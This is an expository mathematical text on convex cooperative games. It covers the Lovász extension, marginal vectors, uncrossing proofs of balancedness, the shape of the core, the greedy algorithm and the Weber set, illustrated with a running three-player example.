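At the point halfway between two coalitions S and T, players who belong to both have one unit of time, and players who belong to only one have half a unit. Everyone in S ∪ T works for the first half, and only the members of S ∩ T continue for the second, so the extension equals ½v(S ∪ T) + ½v(S ∩ T). If the extension is concave, this value is at least the average of its values at S and T, which is ½v(S) + ½v(T). The game then satisfies the union and intersection inequality, so it is convex. László Lovász proved that the converse also holds, stating the result as a function being submodular exactly when its extension is convex.

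In the running example, the point halfway between {1,2} and {1,3} gives player 1 one unit of time and the others half a unit each. The extension there is 1/2, and the average of the two pairs' worths is a, so concavity requires a ≤ 1/2, the same threshold as before. The names therefore cross:

| As the coalition grows, marginal contributions | Game theory | Optimisation | Lovász extension |
|---|---|---|---|
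| never fall | convex | supermodular | concave |
| never rise | concave | submodular | convex |

*Learning with Submodular Functions* points out that submodular functions resemble concave functions in their diminishing returns, but behave like convex functions in optimisation, because efficient algorithms can find their minimum. For an allocation x in a game v, the difference x(S) − v(S) is what coalition S receives beyond its worth. If v is convex, this difference is a submodular function of S, so an algorithm can find the coalition with the smallest surplus without checking every coalition. If that surplus is not negative, x is in the core. This makes it feasible to test an allocation among 100 players, provided that the worth of any given coalition is easy to calculate.

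### Adding games together

The sum of two games gives each coalition the sum of its two worths, so a player's marginal contribution in the sum is the sum of his contributions in the two games. If neither contribution falls as the coalition grows, their sum does not fall either. Sums and positive multiples of convex games are therefore convex, and the same holds for concave games. But the game that gives each coalition the larger of its two worths need not be convex. Suppose one game assigns 1 to every coalition containing player 1 and 0 to the others, and another does the same for player 2. Both are additive and hence convex. If these are the only players, the larger worth is 1 for each player alone and 1 for the pair, so the resulting game is not even superadditive.

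Adding an additive game to v changes player i's contribution to every coalition by the same amount. Comparisons between his contributions stay the same, so v is convex exactly when the sum is. A game can therefore be adjusted in this way to make single players worth 0 without affecting whether it is convex. Grabisch and Kroupa (2018), in *The cone of supermodular games on finite distributive lattices*, show that every convex game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of an additive game and a convex game in which single players are worth 0. In the second game, no player ever has a negative contribution, since he adds 0 to the empty coalition and at least as much to any other.

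*A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (2026) describes the unanimity games as a fundamental class of convex games. In the unanimity game of a coalition T, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. A member of T adds 1 to a coalition that contains the rest of T and still adds 1 if more players join it, so the game is convex. Every game is a sum of unanimity games multiplied by coefficients, which may be negative. If the coefficients of coalitions with two or more members are all non-negative, the game is convex. The telephone network is such a game, with a coefficient of 1 for each pair.

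A convex game can also have negative coefficients. In the running example, each pair has the coefficient a, and the grand coalition has 1 − 3a, its worth of 1 minus the pairs' total of 3a. For a between 1/3 and 1/2, the grand coalition's coefficient is negative but the game is convex. A game is convex exactly when, for every pair {i, j} and every set S of other players, the coefficients of all coalitions made up of i, j and any members of S add up to at least 0. In the running example, this gives a ≥ 0 when S is empty, and a + (1 − 3a) ≥ 0, or a ≤ 1/2 again, when S contains the third player.

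These coefficients can describe a game with many players briefly if only small coalitions have non-zero ones. If those coalitions have at most two members, the game is convex exactly when no pair has a negative coefficient, which takes 4,950 checks for 100 players. If they have up to three, the worst set for a pair {i, j} consists of the players k for whom {i, j, k} has a negative coefficient, so there is still one sum to check for each pair. If they have up to four, whether a player belongs in the worst set can depend on which others are in it. Tiwary recounts that Crama, and Gallo and Simeone, proved that testing convexity is NP-hard in this case, so no efficient test exists unless P = NP.

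Some convex games, called generators here, cannot be written as sums of other convex games, except multiples of themselves. For three players with single worths of 0, the generators are, up to positive multiples, the four unanimity games of the pairs and the grand coalition, and the running example at a = 1/2. Every other convex game with three players and single worths of 0 is a sum of positive multiples of these five. For any a from 0 to 1/2, the running example is 2a times the game with pairs worth 1/2 plus 1 − 2a times the unanimity game of all three players. For four players, Grabisch and Kroupa report that Shapley found 37 generators and noted that little could be said about larger numbers of players. Balanced games present the opposite difficulty, with few generators but very many inequalities.

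A game is both convex and concave exactly when it is additive. In a game that is both, player i's marginal contribution neither falls nor rises as the coalition grows, so it always equals v({i}), the contribution to the empty coalition. Adding the members of S one at a time then shows that v(S) is the sum of their individual worths. Conversely, in an additive game each player contributes the same amount to every coalition, so both inequalities hold.

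## Why convexity guarantees a non-empty core

Shapley proved that every convex game has a non-empty core by constructing a core allocation. Another proof shows that no balanced collection has a weighted worth above v(N), so the core is non-empty by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Each proof uses convexity in only one step.

### Paying each player what he adds

Suppose the players enter one at a time, in any order, and each receives his marginal contribution to those already present. The resulting allocation is the marginal vector x of that order. Its payoffs add up to v(N) in every game, so x is in the core exactly when each coalition receives at least its worth.

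Take a coalition S and one of its members j. Let P be the set of players who entered before j. Some of them may belong to S and others may not, so P contains S ∩ P, the members of S who entered before j. Player j therefore joins at least as many players as he would have joined if only the members of S had entered, in the same order. This is where convexity comes in:

xⱼ = v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P) ≥ v((S ∩ P) ∪ {j}) − v(S ∩ P).

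The right side is what j would add if S formed by itself. Over all members of S, these contributions sum to v(S), because each starts from the worth the previous member reached. Hence x(S) ≥ v(S). Since S was an arbitrary coalition, x is in the core.

In the running example with a = 0.4 and the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 adds 0, player 2 adds 0.4 and player 3 adds 0.6. The allocation (0, 0.4, 0.6) satisfies every coalition:

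| Coalition | Receives | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.6 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {1,3} | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 0.4 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

Players 1 and 3 receive 0.2 more than they could earn as a pair, because player 3 adds 0.6 by joining players 1 and 2 but would add only 0.4 by joining player 1 alone. The coalitions {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3} receive exactly their worth, because no outsider entered before any of their members.

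In the telephone network, where each pair of subscribers is worth 1, the tenth subscriber to join receives 9, the ninth receives 8, and so on down to 0 for the first. The second, fifth and ninth subscribers together receive 1 + 4 + 8 = 13, which is more than the 3 that a network of only those three would be worth.

With a = 0.6 the game is not convex, and the same order gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). Players 1 and 3 now receive 0.4 together but could earn 0.6 as a pair. The inequality above fails because player 3 adds 0.4 to the other two but would add 0.6 to player 1 alone. The players are all alike, so every other order fails too, but the core is still not empty. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) gives the case a = 2/3, with all worths multiplied by 3. The only core allocation there is (1, 1, 1), while every marginal vector has entries 0, 2 and 1 in some order.

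The order in which players enter can greatly affect what they receive. In Andreescu and Šunić's four-player game, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the players 0, 2, 2 and 2. If player 4 enters first and the others keep their order, they receive 0, 3, 3 and 0. Both allocations are in the core. In a convex game, a player never loses by entering later, as long as the others keep their order. A player who enters first receives what he earns alone, the least he can get in any core allocation, and one who enters last receives his marginal contribution to everyone else, which is the most he can get. Nothing in the proof favors one order over another, but any average of marginal vectors is also in the core, including the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders.

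### Uncrossing a balanced collection

We can show directly that a convex game is balanced by starting with any timetable that uses up every player's unit of time and changing it step by step until everyone works together all the time. Because the game is convex, no step lowers the total worth.

Suppose the timetable includes two coalitions S and T, neither of which contains the other. They may overlap or be disjoint. Let α be the smaller of their two weights. Take α away from both S and T, and add α to S ∪ T and to S ∩ T. A player who belongs to both S and T loses 2α and gains 2α. A player who belongs to only one of them loses α and gains α through the union. Every player's time still adds up to 1, so the new collection is balanced. If S and T are disjoint, their intersection is the empty coalition, which is worth nothing and drops out. The total worth changes by

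α[v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) − v(S) − v(T)],

and convexity makes this change non-negative. Researchers in optimisation call the step uncrossing.

We repeat the step until the remaining coalitions are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. Suppose at least two remain. Some player belongs to the largest coalition but to no other, so it takes up all his time and must have weight 1. But a member of the smallest coalition belongs to all of them, so his weights add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Only one coalition can therefore remain. Since every player has time to spend, it must be N with weight 1. Its worth is v(N), and the total never fell along the way, so the original timetable was worth at most v(N).

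For the three pairs with weights of 1/2, this takes two steps. The first uncrosses {1,2} and {1,3}, replacing them with their union {1,2,3} and their intersection {1}. The second uncrosses the disjoint sets {1} and {2,3}, replacing them with their union {1,2,3}.

| Coalitions and weights | Total worth | a = 0.4 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}: 1/2 each | 3a/2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
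| {1,2,3}, {1}, {2,3}: 1/2 each | (1 + a)/2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| {1,2,3}: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a = 0.4, the total rises at both steps. For a = 0.6, it falls by 0.1 at the first step and rises by 0.2 at the second, so the three pairs satisfy the balancedness condition even though one convexity inequality fails. For a = 0.8, it falls by 0.3 and then rises by only 0.1, so the balancedness condition fails and the core is empty.

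Unequal weights require more steps. Take the four-player collection with weights of 1/3 on {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} and 2/3 on {2,3,4}, and list each coalition once for every third of its weight. In Andreescu and Šunić's game, uncrossing one pair of entries at a time gives:

| Coalitions, each with weight 1/3 | Total worth |
|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4}, {2,3,4} | 10/3 |
| N, {2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4} | 11/3 |
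| N, N, {2}, {3}, {1,4} | 4 |
| N, N, {3}, {1,2,4} | 5 |
| N, N, N | 6 |

### Why the process ends

Uncrossing eventually ends, even though uncrossing two coalitions can create new pairs that need uncrossing. *Projections, Entropy and Sumsets* (Balister and Bollobás, 2007) proves this using the sum of the squares of the coalitions' sizes. If S has p members outside T, and T has q members outside S, replacing S and T with their union and intersection raises this sum by 2pq. Neither coalition contains the other, so p and q are at least 1 and the sum rises by at least 2.

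To apply this to a timetable, it is enough to consider minimal balanced collections. Their weights are the unique solution of a system of equations with coefficients 0 and 1, so they are fractions with some common denominator k. As in the four-player example, we list each coalition a number of times equal to k times its weight, so every player appears in exactly k of the listed coalitions. The sizes therefore add up to kn, and no coalition has more than n members, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed kn². Since this sum rises by at least 2 each time, it can rise only finitely often. For the three pairs, k is 2 and the sum goes from 12 to 14 to 18, which is the limit. In the four-player example, it goes from 30 through 34, 38 and 42 to 48.

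Bando and colleagues use a similar quantity to avoid following the process. In their argument, adapted here to convex games, a timetable is chosen from those with the highest total worth so that the weighted sum of its squared coalition sizes is as large as possible. Such a timetable exists because the set of timetables is closed and bounded. If two of its coalitions were not nested, uncrossing them would keep the total worth at its maximum and raise the sum of squares, contradicting the choice. All its coalitions are therefore nested, so the timetable consists of N alone and the maximum total worth is v(N). This version also covers irrational weights.

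Neither argument shows that uncrossing finishes quickly. When the two weights differ, the heavier coalition stays in the collection with its remaining weight and may need uncrossing again. Hurkens, Lovasz and colleagues give a three-player example in *How to Tidy up Your Set-system?*, where the collection contains {1}, {2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and N. Uncrossing {1,3} and {2,3} produces {3}, and {2,3} stays if it is the heavier of the two. Uncrossing {1} and {3} then produces {1,3}, and {1} stays if it is the heavier. The collection is now the same as at the start. Some weight has moved to N, but the cycle may repeat many times if the weights are very unequal. Hurkens and colleagues show that a careful choice of pairs prevents this. The basic rule is to uncross the pair with the largest union and, among ties, the pair with the most members in total. If the coalitions also enter the process one at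 a time, the number of steps is at most a constant times the number of players times the number of coalitions, whatever the weights.

### Players with unequal amounts of time

Uncrossing also works on lists of coalitions that are not balanced. Balister and Bollobás show that the choice of pairs to uncross does not affect the final nested list. Its largest coalition consists of the players who belonged to at least one of the original coalitions, the next of those who belonged to at least two, and so on. In a convex game, the nested list is worth at least as much as the original. Balister and Bollobás state the result for entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a group of random variables and behaves like a concave game, so their inequality is reversed.

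For example, {1,2}, {1,3} and {4} become N and {1}, because player 1 belongs to two of the three coalitions and the others belong to one each. In Andreescu and Šunić's game, uncrossing raises the total worth from 4 to 6. Player 1 has two units of time and the others have one each. They do best if they all work together for one unit and player 1 works alone for the other.

The Lovász extension gives the total earned under this schedule. In a convex game, no other schedule earns more, whatever amounts of time the players have. Balancedness is the special case of this result in which all players have the same amount of time, so nobody leaves early.

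### Subgames of convex games

Every subgame of a convex game is convex. If S and T are subsets of a coalition M, so are S ∪ T and S ∩ T, so every inequality v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) required for the subgame on M already holds in the whole game. Each subgame therefore has a non-empty core, which makes a convex game totally balanced. The four-player game in which players 1, 2 and 3 form a majority game among themselves has a non-empty core, but it is not convex because the subgame on those three players has an empty core.

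A single order of the players gives a core allocation for every subgame. Each member of a coalition receives what he adds to the members who come before him in the order. With a = 0.4 and the order 1, 2, 3, player 3 receives 0 alone, 0.4 in a pair with either of the others, and 0.6 when all three work together. When a coalition grows, the set of members before a given player grows or stays the same, so by convexity his payoff never falls and he has no reason to keep newcomers out.

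Game theorists call such a plan a population monotonic allocation scheme. It divides v(S) among the members of every coalition S so that no player's payoff falls when the coalition grows. Any game with such a scheme is totally balanced, because when a coalition T is part of a larger coalition S, its members receive at least as much in S as in T, and their payoffs in T add up to v(T). According to *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games*, convex games have population monotonic schemes, so they are totally balanced and therefore balanced.

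A game can have such a scheme without being convex. When a = 0.6, the game is not convex and none of its marginal vectors is in the core. But each player can receive 0 alone, 0.3 in a pair and 1/3 when all three work together, so no payoff falls as a coalition grows.

Total balancedness does not imply convexity, but a stronger condition on the subgames, exactness, does. A game is exact if, for every coalition S, some core allocation gives S exactly v(S). Convex games are exact because any order in which the members of S enter first gives them v(S) in total. Azrieli and Lehrer (2004), in *On Concavification and Convex Games*, show that a game is convex if and only if all its subgames, including the game itself, are exact.

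For the converse, suppose every subgame is exact, and let i and j be two players outside S. The subgame on S ∪ {i, j} has a core allocation x with x(S) = v(S). Then

v(S ∪ {i}) + v(S ∪ {j}) ≤ x(S ∪ {i}) + x(S ∪ {j}) = x(S ∪ {i, j}) + x(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) + v(S),

which is the two-player form of convexity. With a = 0.6, the whole game is not exact. A core allocation pays nobody more than 0.4, so player 1 must receive at least 0.2, although he is worth 0 alone.

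### What each proof needs

The marginal-vector proof constructs an allocation from only n worths, one for each stage of the order, so in a ten-player game it uses 10 of the 1,023 worths. Bando and colleagues point out that this immediately gives a core allocation of a convex game. The proof needs no linear programming. Since the core is non-empty, the easy half of the Bondareva–Shapley theorem then shows that the game is balanced. Madiman's *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2008) derives balancedness this way.

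Uncrossing produces no allocation. It shows that the game is balanced, and the existence of a core allocation then depends on the harder half of the theorem. But it also shows which convexity inequalities a given balancedness condition needs. For the three pairs, the two steps add up to

v(N) − ½[v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3})] = ½[v(N) + v({1}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3})] + ½[v(N) − v({1}) − v({2,3})].

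If both brackets on the right are non-negative, so is the left side. The condition for the three pairs therefore follows from the inequality for two overlapping pairs and one case of superadditivity.

Madiman and Tetali (2009), in *Information Inequalities for Joint Distributions, with Interpretations and Applications*, prove balancedness directly from an order of the players, without uncrossing. They state the result for submodular functions, so the inequalities reverse for convex games. The proof assigns each coalition S in a balanced collection a credit equal to what S adds to the players who come before all of its members. For each member of S, these players and the earlier members of S are all among its predecessors, so by convexity S's credit is at most the total its members receive in the marginal vector. Summed over the collection with the balancing weights, the members' payoffs equal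 v(N), so the weighted credits add up to at most v(N).

By convexity, a coalition's credit is also at least its worth, so the inequality is stronger than balancedness. With a = 0.4 and the order 1, 2, 3, the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} each have a credit of 0.4, because nobody comes before player 1. The pair {2,3} has a credit of 1, the worth it adds when it joins player 1. With weights of 1/2, the credits sum to 0.9 and the pairs' worths to 0.6, so the credits come much closer to v(N) = 1.

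Both of the main proofs can also succeed in games that are not convex. For a fixed order, the marginal-vector proof compares each player's contribution to all the players before him with his contribution to each smaller group of them. For ten players this takes 1,013 comparisons (2ⁿ − n − 1 in general), while the definition of convexity has 191,710. In Dehez and Pacini's rescaled game, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 0, 0.6 and 0.775. The game is not convex, but all four comparisons hold for the order 1, 2, 3. Player 2 adds 0 both alone and to player 1. Player 3 adds 1 to players 1 and 2 together, but only 0 alone, 0.6 to player 1 and 0.775 to player 2. The marginal vector (0, 0, 1) is therefore in the core. The order 3, 1, 2 fails because its marginal vector gives players 2 and 3 a total of 0.4, less than the 0.775 they can get together.

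Which coalitions are uncrossed first matters in the same way. In this game, starting with {1,2} and {1,3} raises the total worth at both steps. Starting with {1,3} and {2,3} lowers it at the first step, because their worths add to 1.375, while their union and intersection are together worth only 1.

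## The shape of the core in a convex game

Shapley proved that the corners of a convex game's core are exactly the marginal vectors, so the core is the set of all weighted averages of these vectors. A corner is a core allocation that does not lie halfway between two other core allocations. The proof depends on which coalitions receive exactly their worth.

### Coalitions that receive exactly their worth

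Call a coalition S tight at a core allocation x if x(S) = v(S). The empty coalition and N are always tight. In a convex game, if S and T are tight, so are their union and their intersection, because

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≤ x(S ∪ T) + x(S ∩ T) = x(S) + x(T) = v(S) + v(T).

The first inequality follows from convexity, and the second holds because x is in the core. The two ends are equal, so both inequalities are equalities.

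This can fail in a game that is not convex. In the running example with a = 0.6, the allocation (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is in the core. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} each receive exactly their worth of 0.6, but their intersection, player 1, receives 0.2 and is worth 0. Studený and Kroupa list fifteen equivalent conditions for convexity. One of them is that the core is non-empty and that, at every core allocation, unions and intersections of tight coalitions are tight.

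### The marginal vectors are the corners

Let x be the marginal vector of some order in a convex game. For every k, the coalition of the first k players in that order is tight at x, meaning it receives exactly its worth. Suppose x lies halfway between two core allocations y and z. Each of these coalitions receives at least its worth under both y and z, and the two amounts average to its worth, so it receives exactly its worth under both. This fixes the first player's payoff, then the second's, and so on to the last. Hence y and z both equal x, so x is a corner of the core.

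For the converse, let x be a corner. Take a longest chain of tight coalitions from the empty coalition to N, each containing the one before. If every step adds one player, x is the marginal vector of the order in which the players are added. Suppose instead that some step from A to B adds at least two players, i and j.

- If every tight coalition contains both i and j or neither, a small transfer between them, in either direction, leaves the tight coalitions' totals unchanged. All other coalitions receive more than their worth, so they can bear a small loss. Both transfers lead to core allocations, and x lies halfway between them, so x is not a corner.
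- If some tight coalition S contains i but not j, then (A ∪ S) ∩ B is also tight. It contains A and i but not j, so it fits between A and B, and the chain was not as long as possible.

Both cases contradict the assumptions, so every step adds exactly one player.

Tiwary notes that the corners of the core are not known for games in general, although the core never has more than 2ⁿ − 2 facets. For a convex game, the corners can be found by calculating the marginal vectors and discarding repetitions. In Andreescu and Šunić's four-player game, the 24 orders give 16 corners. Four orders give (0, 3, 3, 0), those in which players 1 and 4 enter before the other two. In the telephone network, each place in the order of entry gives a different payoff, so no two orders give the same vector. With ten subscribers, the core has 3,628,800 corners.

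### The core of the running example

With a = 0.4, each core payoff is between 0 and 0.6, and the three payoffs add up to 1. The six orders give six different corners:

| Order | Corner | Tight coalitions besides ∅ and N |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | {1}, {1,2} |
| 1, 3, 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | {1}, {1,3} |
| 2, 1, 3 | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | {2}, {1,2} |
| 2, 3, 1 | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | {2}, {2,3} |
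| 3, 1, 2 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | {3}, {1,3} |
| 3, 2, 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | {3}, {2,3} |

The core is a hexagon. In the drawing, player 1's payoff increases towards the top, player 2's towards the lower left and player 3's towards the lower right:

```
         (0.6, 0.4, 0)  ____________  (0.6, 0, 0.4)
                       /            \
                      /              \
      (0.4, 0.6, 0)  /                \  (0.4, 0, 0.6)
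                     \                /
                      \              /
                       \            /
                        \          /
                         \        /
           (0, 0.6, 0.4)  \______/  (0, 0.4, 0.6)
```

Along each side, one coalition is tight. On the top side, players 2 and 3 together receive exactly 0.4, and on the bottom side, player 1 receives exactly 0. These two sides are parallel because the two coalitions are complementary, so if one receives a fixed amount, the other does too. Two sides meet at each corner, and one of their two coalitions contains the other.

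Swapping two consecutive players in the order of entry leads to an adjacent corner, and only those two players' payoffs change along the side between the corners. Along the top side, for example, 0.4 moves between players 2 and 3 while player 1 keeps 0.6.

When a = 1/3, all six sides have the same length. When a = 0, the core is the whole triangle of non-negative divisions, with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). When a = 1/2, the corners are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). In both limiting cases, two orders lead to each corner.

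### The Shapley value and the dimension of the core

The Shapley value of a convex game is in the core. Shapley described it as the centre of gravity of the core's corners, which is correct if each corner is counted once for every order of the players that leads to it. In Andreescu and Šunić's game, the Shapley value is (5/3, 5/3, 5/3, 1), whereas counting each of the 16 corners only once gives (15/8, 25/16, 25/16, 1).

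The Shapley value of a convex game is a weighted average of the core's corners, with positive weight on each, so it lies in the relative interior of the core. A coalition therefore receives exactly its worth under the Shapley value only if it does so in every core allocation.

That happens when the game splits into separate parts. Maschler and colleagues call a game decomposable if the players form two or more groups T₁, …, T_u such that every coalition is worth the sum of what its members in each group are worth. For a convex game, it is enough that v(N) = v(T₁) + … + v(T_u). Applying convexity to S and each group in turn gives

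v(S) + v(T₁) + … + v(T_u) ≤ v(N) + v(S ∩ T₁) + … + v(S ∩ T_u),

so v(S) is at most the sum of its parts, and superadditivity makes it at least that sum.

The core of a decomposable game consists of every combination of core allocations of its parts. Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, players 3 and 4 can earn another 1 together, and nobody can earn anything else. The core is then a square, since each pair can divide its 1 in any way, and the 24 orders of the players lead to only four corners. The core of an n-player convex game that is not decomposable has the full n − 1 dimensions.

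### Exactness

Convex games are exact, so v(S) is the smallest total that a coalition S receives in any core allocation. The core therefore determines the worth of every coalition, so two different convex games on the same players cannot have the same core.

If a game is not convex, its core may not determine every coalition's worth. With a = 0.6, every core allocation gives each player at least 0.2, so raising the single-player worths from 0 to 0.2 leaves the core unchanged. The game with the raised worths is convex, so the core at a = 0.6 has the shape of a convex game's core even though the original game is not convex.

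Several coalitions can receive exactly their worth at the same time if each contains the one before, because a single order of the players can start with the smallest coalition and complete each larger one in turn. This may be impossible for other combinations. With a = 0.4, if {1,2} and {1,3} both received 0.4, players 3 and 2 would receive 0.6 each, or 1.2 together, which is more than the total of 1.

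Madiman applies this to data compression, where several sources compress related data separately and a single receiver reconstructs all of it. The coalitional constraints set the least total data rate for each group of sources, and the resulting game is convex. Exactness means that, for any one group, some division of the total rate is best both for everyone together and for that group. If the sources can drop out only in a known order, one division can be best at every stage.

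A convex game also has what William Sharkey called a large core. If payments give every coalition at least its worth but add up to more than v(N), we can reach a core allocation by reducing some payments without raising any. We lower one player's payment until some coalition containing that player is tight, meaning that it receives exactly its worth, and then do the same for each of the other players in turn. Every player then belongs to a tight coalition. Because the game is convex, the union of tight coalitions is tight, so N is tight and the payments add up to v(N).

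### The converse

Ichiishi (1981), in *Super-modularity*, proved that convex games are the only games whose marginal vectors are all in the core.

The proof takes one step. Let S be any coalition and i and j two players outside it. Take an order in which the members of S enter first, then i, then j. The members of S receive v(S) in total, and j receives v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}). Since the marginal vector is in the core, S ∪ {j} receives at least its worth:

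v(S) + v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}).

Rearranged, this is the two-player form of convexity for S, i and j.

### How few marginal vectors are enough

The two-player inequality for a given S, i and j can be tested with any order in which the members of S enter first, then i and j in either order, then everyone else. These orders form a block. Each inequality has one block, so there are 6 blocks for three players and 80 for five. If a collection of orders includes at least one from every block, and the marginal vectors of all its orders are in the core, the game is convex.

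Rafels and Ybern showed in *Even and odd marginal worth vectors, Owen’s multilinear extension and convex games* (1995) that half of the orders are enough. An order is even if an even number of swaps between neighbours turns it into 1, 2, …, n, and odd otherwise. Swapping i and j turns an even order into an odd one but keeps it in the same block. Every block therefore contains both an even order and an odd one, so the even orders alone cover all the blocks, as do the odd orders.

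van Velzen, Hamers and Norde (2003), in *Characterizing Convexity of Games using Marginal Vectors*, found the smallest number that is enough. They first showed that covering every block is also necessary. If a collection of orders misses the block of S, i and j, let S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} be worth 1, and let any other coalition T be worth the larger of 0 and |T| − |S| − 1, where |T| is the number of members of T. This game is not convex, but the marginal vectors of all orders outside the missed block are in its core.

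For each possible size k of S, an order belongs to exactly one block, because its first k players determine S and its next two determine i and j. The number of orders needed is therefore at least the number of blocks for any single k. For five players, there are 10 blocks with k = 0, 30 with k = 1, 30 with k = 2 and 10 with k = 3, so at least 30 orders are needed.

van Velzen and colleagues proved that this many are also sufficient. They start with one order from each block of the most numerous size, which for an odd number of players is k = (n − 1)/2. If this collection misses a smaller block, they exchange two of the early players in one of the orders so that the collection covers the missing block without losing any it needs. They then do the same for the larger blocks. To make sure that a suitable exchange always exists, they seat the players around a table and use the seating to decide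 which of i and j should enter first. For odd n, the minimum is

n! / (2 · ((n − 3)/2)! · ((n − 1)/2)!),

and for even n it is n! / (2 · ((n − 2)/2)! · ((n − 2)/2)!).

| Players | All orders | Half of the orders | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 6 | 720 | 360 | 90 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 2,520 | 210 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 20,160 | 560 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 181,440 | 1,260 |
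| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,814,400 | 3,150 |

Whether a set of orders is enough to establish convexity depends on which orders it contains as well as how many. For three players, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are enough. The four orders that start with player 1 or player 2 are not, because in none of them does player 1 or player 2 join player 3 alone. For example, if a coalition is worth 1 when it contains player 3 and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise, those four orders all give the core allocation (0, 0, 1), but the game is not convex.

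The result does not give a faster test of convexity. With ten players, comparing 3,150 marginal vectors with the worths of all 1,022 coalitions smaller than the grand coalition takes more than three million comparisons, while checking the two-player form takes 11,520.

### The greedy algorithm

Suppose a mediator wants to choose the core allocation with the largest weighted total w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weight wᵢ measures how much a unit of money paid to player i matters. This is a linear program with a constraint for every coalition, so with 100 players there are about 10³⁰ constraints. Jack Edmonds showed in *Submodular Functions, Matroids, and Certain Polyhedra* (1970) that problems of this kind can be solved by sorting the players by weight. In a convex game, the mediator lets the players enter in order of increasing weight and pays each one their marginal contribution. With 100 players,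 this requires the worths of only 100 coalitions.

The algorithm is called greedy because the player with the largest weight enters last and receives the most he can get in the core. The player with the next largest weight receives the most he can get given that payment, and so on.

With a = 0.4 and weights of 3, 1 and 2, the order is 2, 3, 1 and the allocation is (0.6, 0, 0.4), with a weighted total of 2.6. To see that no core allocation does better, write the weighted total as

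3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + (x₁ + x₃) + x₁.

The first bracket is 1. The second is at most 1, because player 2 must receive at least 0. The last term is at most 0.6, because players 2 and 3 must receive at least 0.4. The greedy allocation reaches all three limits.

The same argument works for any weights. With the players sorted from lowest to highest weight, the weighted total is a multiple of v(N) plus non-negative multiples of the totals received by the last player, the last two players, and so on. In any game, a core allocation gives the last players in the order at most v(N) minus the worth of those who entered before them, and the marginal vector gives them exactly that. So no core allocation can have a larger weighted total than this marginal vector. We need convexity only to ensure that the marginal vector is in the core. With a = 0.6, the same weights give the marginal vector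 (0.4, 0, 0.6), which is outside the core and has a weighted total of 2.4. The best core allocation is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), with a weighted total of 2.2.

Edmonds worked with submodular functions and limits on how much each group may receive. In *Submodular functions and polymatroids*, Schrijver shows how to turn Edmonds's results into results for supermodular functions by reversing the signs. He credits the formula for the corners to both Edmonds and Shapley, who, Madiman notes, developed their theories in parallel in the mid-1960s and knew of each other's work. Schrijver also cites Dunstan and Welsh's 1973 result that the greedy algorithm succeeds on exactly the sets Edmonds studied.

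If all the worths in a convex game are whole numbers, so are the payoffs at every corner of the core, because each payoff is a difference between two worths. The core therefore contains allocations that are possible with indivisible items. *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (2026) uses the connection with Edmonds's theory to look for the most equitable of these allocations.

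The core of a convex game also contains an allocation that is at least as equal as any other core allocation by every measure that adds up the same convex function of each payoff, such as the sum of squares. *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra* (Schoot Uiterkamp, 2023) shows that this remains true when players start with different amounts of money and represent different numbers of people. Cores of convex games are the only closed, bounded convex sets that contain such an allocation for every choice of these amounts and numbers.

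### The Weber set

The Weber set of a game consists of its marginal vectors and all their weighted averages. Robert Weber proved in 1988 that the core of every game, convex or not, lies in its Weber set. Most proofs use induction on the number of players, but *A short proof of the inclusion of the core in the Weber set* (1992) takes two pages and relies on a standard result in convex analysis.

Every core allocation x is in the Weber set. If x were outside it, a hyperplane would separate x from the set, because the set is closed and convex. Some choice of weights would then give x a larger weighted total than every marginal vector. But for any weights, the marginal vector obtained by adding players from lowest weight to highest has a weighted total at least as large as that of x, which is a contradiction.

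The core and the Weber set are equal exactly when the game is convex. If the game is convex, every marginal vector is in the core, and so are all their averages. Conversely, if the two sets are equal, every marginal vector is in the core, so the game is convex by Ichiishi's result.

In the running example, the marginal vectors at both a = 0.4 and a = 0.6 are the six arrangements of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the Weber set is the same hexagon. At a = 0.4, the core is the whole hexagon. At a = 0.6, the core is a triangle in the middle with one thirteenth of the hexagon's area, and its corners are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). At a = 0.8, the Weber set is a hexagon whose corners are the six arrangements of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the core is empty.

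### The stable set

In a convex game, several solution concepts that can otherwise differ widely from the core coincide with it or with a single point in it. They are all defined on the set of imputations, the allocations of v(N) that give each player at least what that player could get alone.

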